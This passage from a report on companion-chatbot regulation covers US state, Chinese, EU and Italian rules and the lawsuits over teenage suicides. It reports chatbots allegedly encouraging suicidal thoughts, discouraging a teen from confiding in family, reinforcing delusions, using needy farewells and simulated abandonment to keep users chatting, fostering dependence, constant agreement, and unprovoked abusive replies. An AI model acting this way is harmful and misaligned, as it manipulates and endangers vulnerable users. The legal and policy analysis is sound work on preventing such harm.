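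All four laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. These duties don't cover everything in the reply, so a chatbot could give the correct helpline number in a contemptuous message and still have made the referral.

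California and Oregon also require companies to file yearly reports. From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that many users were in danger, that the system for detecting crises worked well or that it raised many false alarms, so the count will be a poor measure of how well a chatbot treats people.

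California's chatbot law was the first to let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Plaintiffs must show that a violation injured them, but they can receive $1,000 per violation without putting a dollar amount on the injury. Thirty violations would cost $30,000, about as much as China's largest fine. In Washington, a court can triple a user's actual damages, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq.

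Oregon's and Washington's rules on manipulation come closest to regulating tone. Just Security gives simulated abandonment as an example of what these rules prohibit, which would include a character accusing a teenager of leaving it. The rules protect only minors, whereas China's ban on inducing dependence applies to users of all ages.

Deciding which products count as companions is difficult. MultiState finds that the Oregon and Washington laws don't clearly separate a companion from a customer service bot. Singer and Sheehan describe a technical test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed in China. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, this recognition affects its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. A general assistant consoling someone after a bereavement could easily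 meet two.

### Federal, European and Italian rules

Congress had not passed a companion chatbot law by the summer of 2026. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* tracked three federal proposals and 98 bills in 34 states. One bipartisan bill from Senator Josh Hawley is meant to protect children from what its sponsors call predatory chatbots.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to minors and inform users about risks. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

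The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, a rule in force since 2 August 2026 according to Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, particularly the duties for high-risk systems, because they are difficult to put into practice, according to LexBlog. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of weaknesses such as those linked to age.

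These bans require a material change in someone's behaviour and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. Geopolitechs argues that a companion designed to hook its users would clearly break them, but that seems too confident. A needy farewell that keeps a user chatting for another 80 seconds would hardly meet those requirements, and an insult may not be meant to change behaviour at all.

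In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It faulted the company's legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice and its lack of age checks. Since October 2025, Italy has also required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. These rules can keep children away from a cruel character, but they don't govern what the character writes to adults.

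### The deaths alleged in court

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, together with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case continue. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether the app caused the death, and a trial judge's early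 ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the case, and an AI governance expert told Fortune (2026) that such deaths may have worried China's regulators.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke the terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

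Another suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the conspiratorial delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. California has grouped related chatbot cases in a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so that one judge can decide shared questions, but each family must still prove what happened in its own case.

Governments have gone to court too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state suits followed on 14 October.

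### What the plaintiffs must prove

To win a claim of defective design, a plaintiff must show that the chatbot is a product, that its design is defective, and that the defect helped cause an injury. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs point to features such as memory, a humanlike manner and constant agreement. Complaints cite the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as evidence of constant agreement. The companies answer that product law doesn't apply because a chatbot is a service that conveys ideas.

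Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas helps plaintiffs more with some complaints than with others. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a character's jealous manner consists of words, and a court might reject most of the claim if it treated those words as protected speech. OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what other people post, but this defence fits poorly with text that OpenAI's own model wrote.

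Plaintiffs can strengthen a design claim by showing that a safer design was possible. In strict liability cases, California's state courts generally let them use a company's later improvements to show this, but many other courts don't. OpenAI's reports of how much its October 2025 update improved ChatGPT's replies could therefore become evidence about the earlier versions.

To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, and that a proper warning would probably have prevented the harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That makes it easier to prove that the company knew of the risk from then on, but Adam Raine had already died that April. Companies can point to the warnings in their terms and on their screens, and can plausibly argue that someone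 in a crisis would have ignored another warning.

Causation is the hardest thing to prove in cases about deaths. The research on delusions and suicidal thoughts can't show what a chatbot did to one person, and companies argue that suicide is an independent act with many causes. However, the plaintiff usually needs to prove only that the product was a substantial factor in the death, so an earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim. A complete chat log may also give families better evidence than they have in most suicide cases. A log with 100 referrals to a helpline supports the company, unless it also contains messages that undermined those referrals.

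Claims about deceptive safety statements avoid much of this difficulty. The plaintiff must show that a company's statement about safety was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A private plaintiff usually also has to show a resulting loss, but a state seeking penalties generally doesn't need to prove that the statement caused a death. The free speech defence is also weaker, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Companies can answer that their statements were true, or that statements such as "We care about safety" are too vague for anyone to rely on. A state can more easily test a specific claim such as "our chatbot is safe for teenagers".

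Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* expected states to use existing consumer protection law in this way. More than 40 states had already signed a letter demanding changes. None of the three theories offers much to someone like Vidhay Reddy, who was frightened for a day or so by a single message, because courts rarely award damages for distress unless it is severe or accompanies a physical injury.

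### Whether a law can regulate tone

A flat ban on abusive messages would be simple to write, but every large service would break it. If every recipient sued and won $1,000 per message, the 7,300 abusive replies a year in the earlier example would cost a service $7.3 million. Abusive replies are also too rare for a regulator to verify an improvement by random sampling.

Because these failures are so rare, it makes more sense to require specific conduct from the company. China's measures already require providers to monitor their services, keep logs and correct faults. A legislature could also require companies to investigate each confirmed case of unprovoked abuse and publish the cause. Under such a rule, the public would have learned far more about the messages from Gemini and Yuanbao than the companies disclosed.

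Frequent behaviour is easier to regulate directly. De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test used only 200 conversations per app, so a regulator could repeat it in a few days. If none of the 200 replies was manipulative, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. This kind of test could check compliance with Article 19 of the Chinese measures and the American rules on simulated abandonment, because they concern what a chatbot does at a recognisable moment.

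Dependence and excessive agreement are much harder to regulate. Zhang Linghan says that China has no measurable threshold for when a chatbot is inducing addiction, or for when a user's emotions require someone to step in. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the unclear definitions, and propose that the law consider users' mental condition as well as their age. That would direct protection towards the people most at risk, but it would require companies to judge their users' mental health, which would produce false alarms.

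Someone who asks for a roast, or opens a chat with Alice the Bully, wants an insulting reply, so a workable rule against hostile messages would have to target abuse that the user didn't request and make the abuse easy to stop. In the United States, courts might still strike down such a rule if they decide that chatbot output is speech, because the rule would penalise messages for their content. Rules requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, or to let users leave, would be easier to defend.
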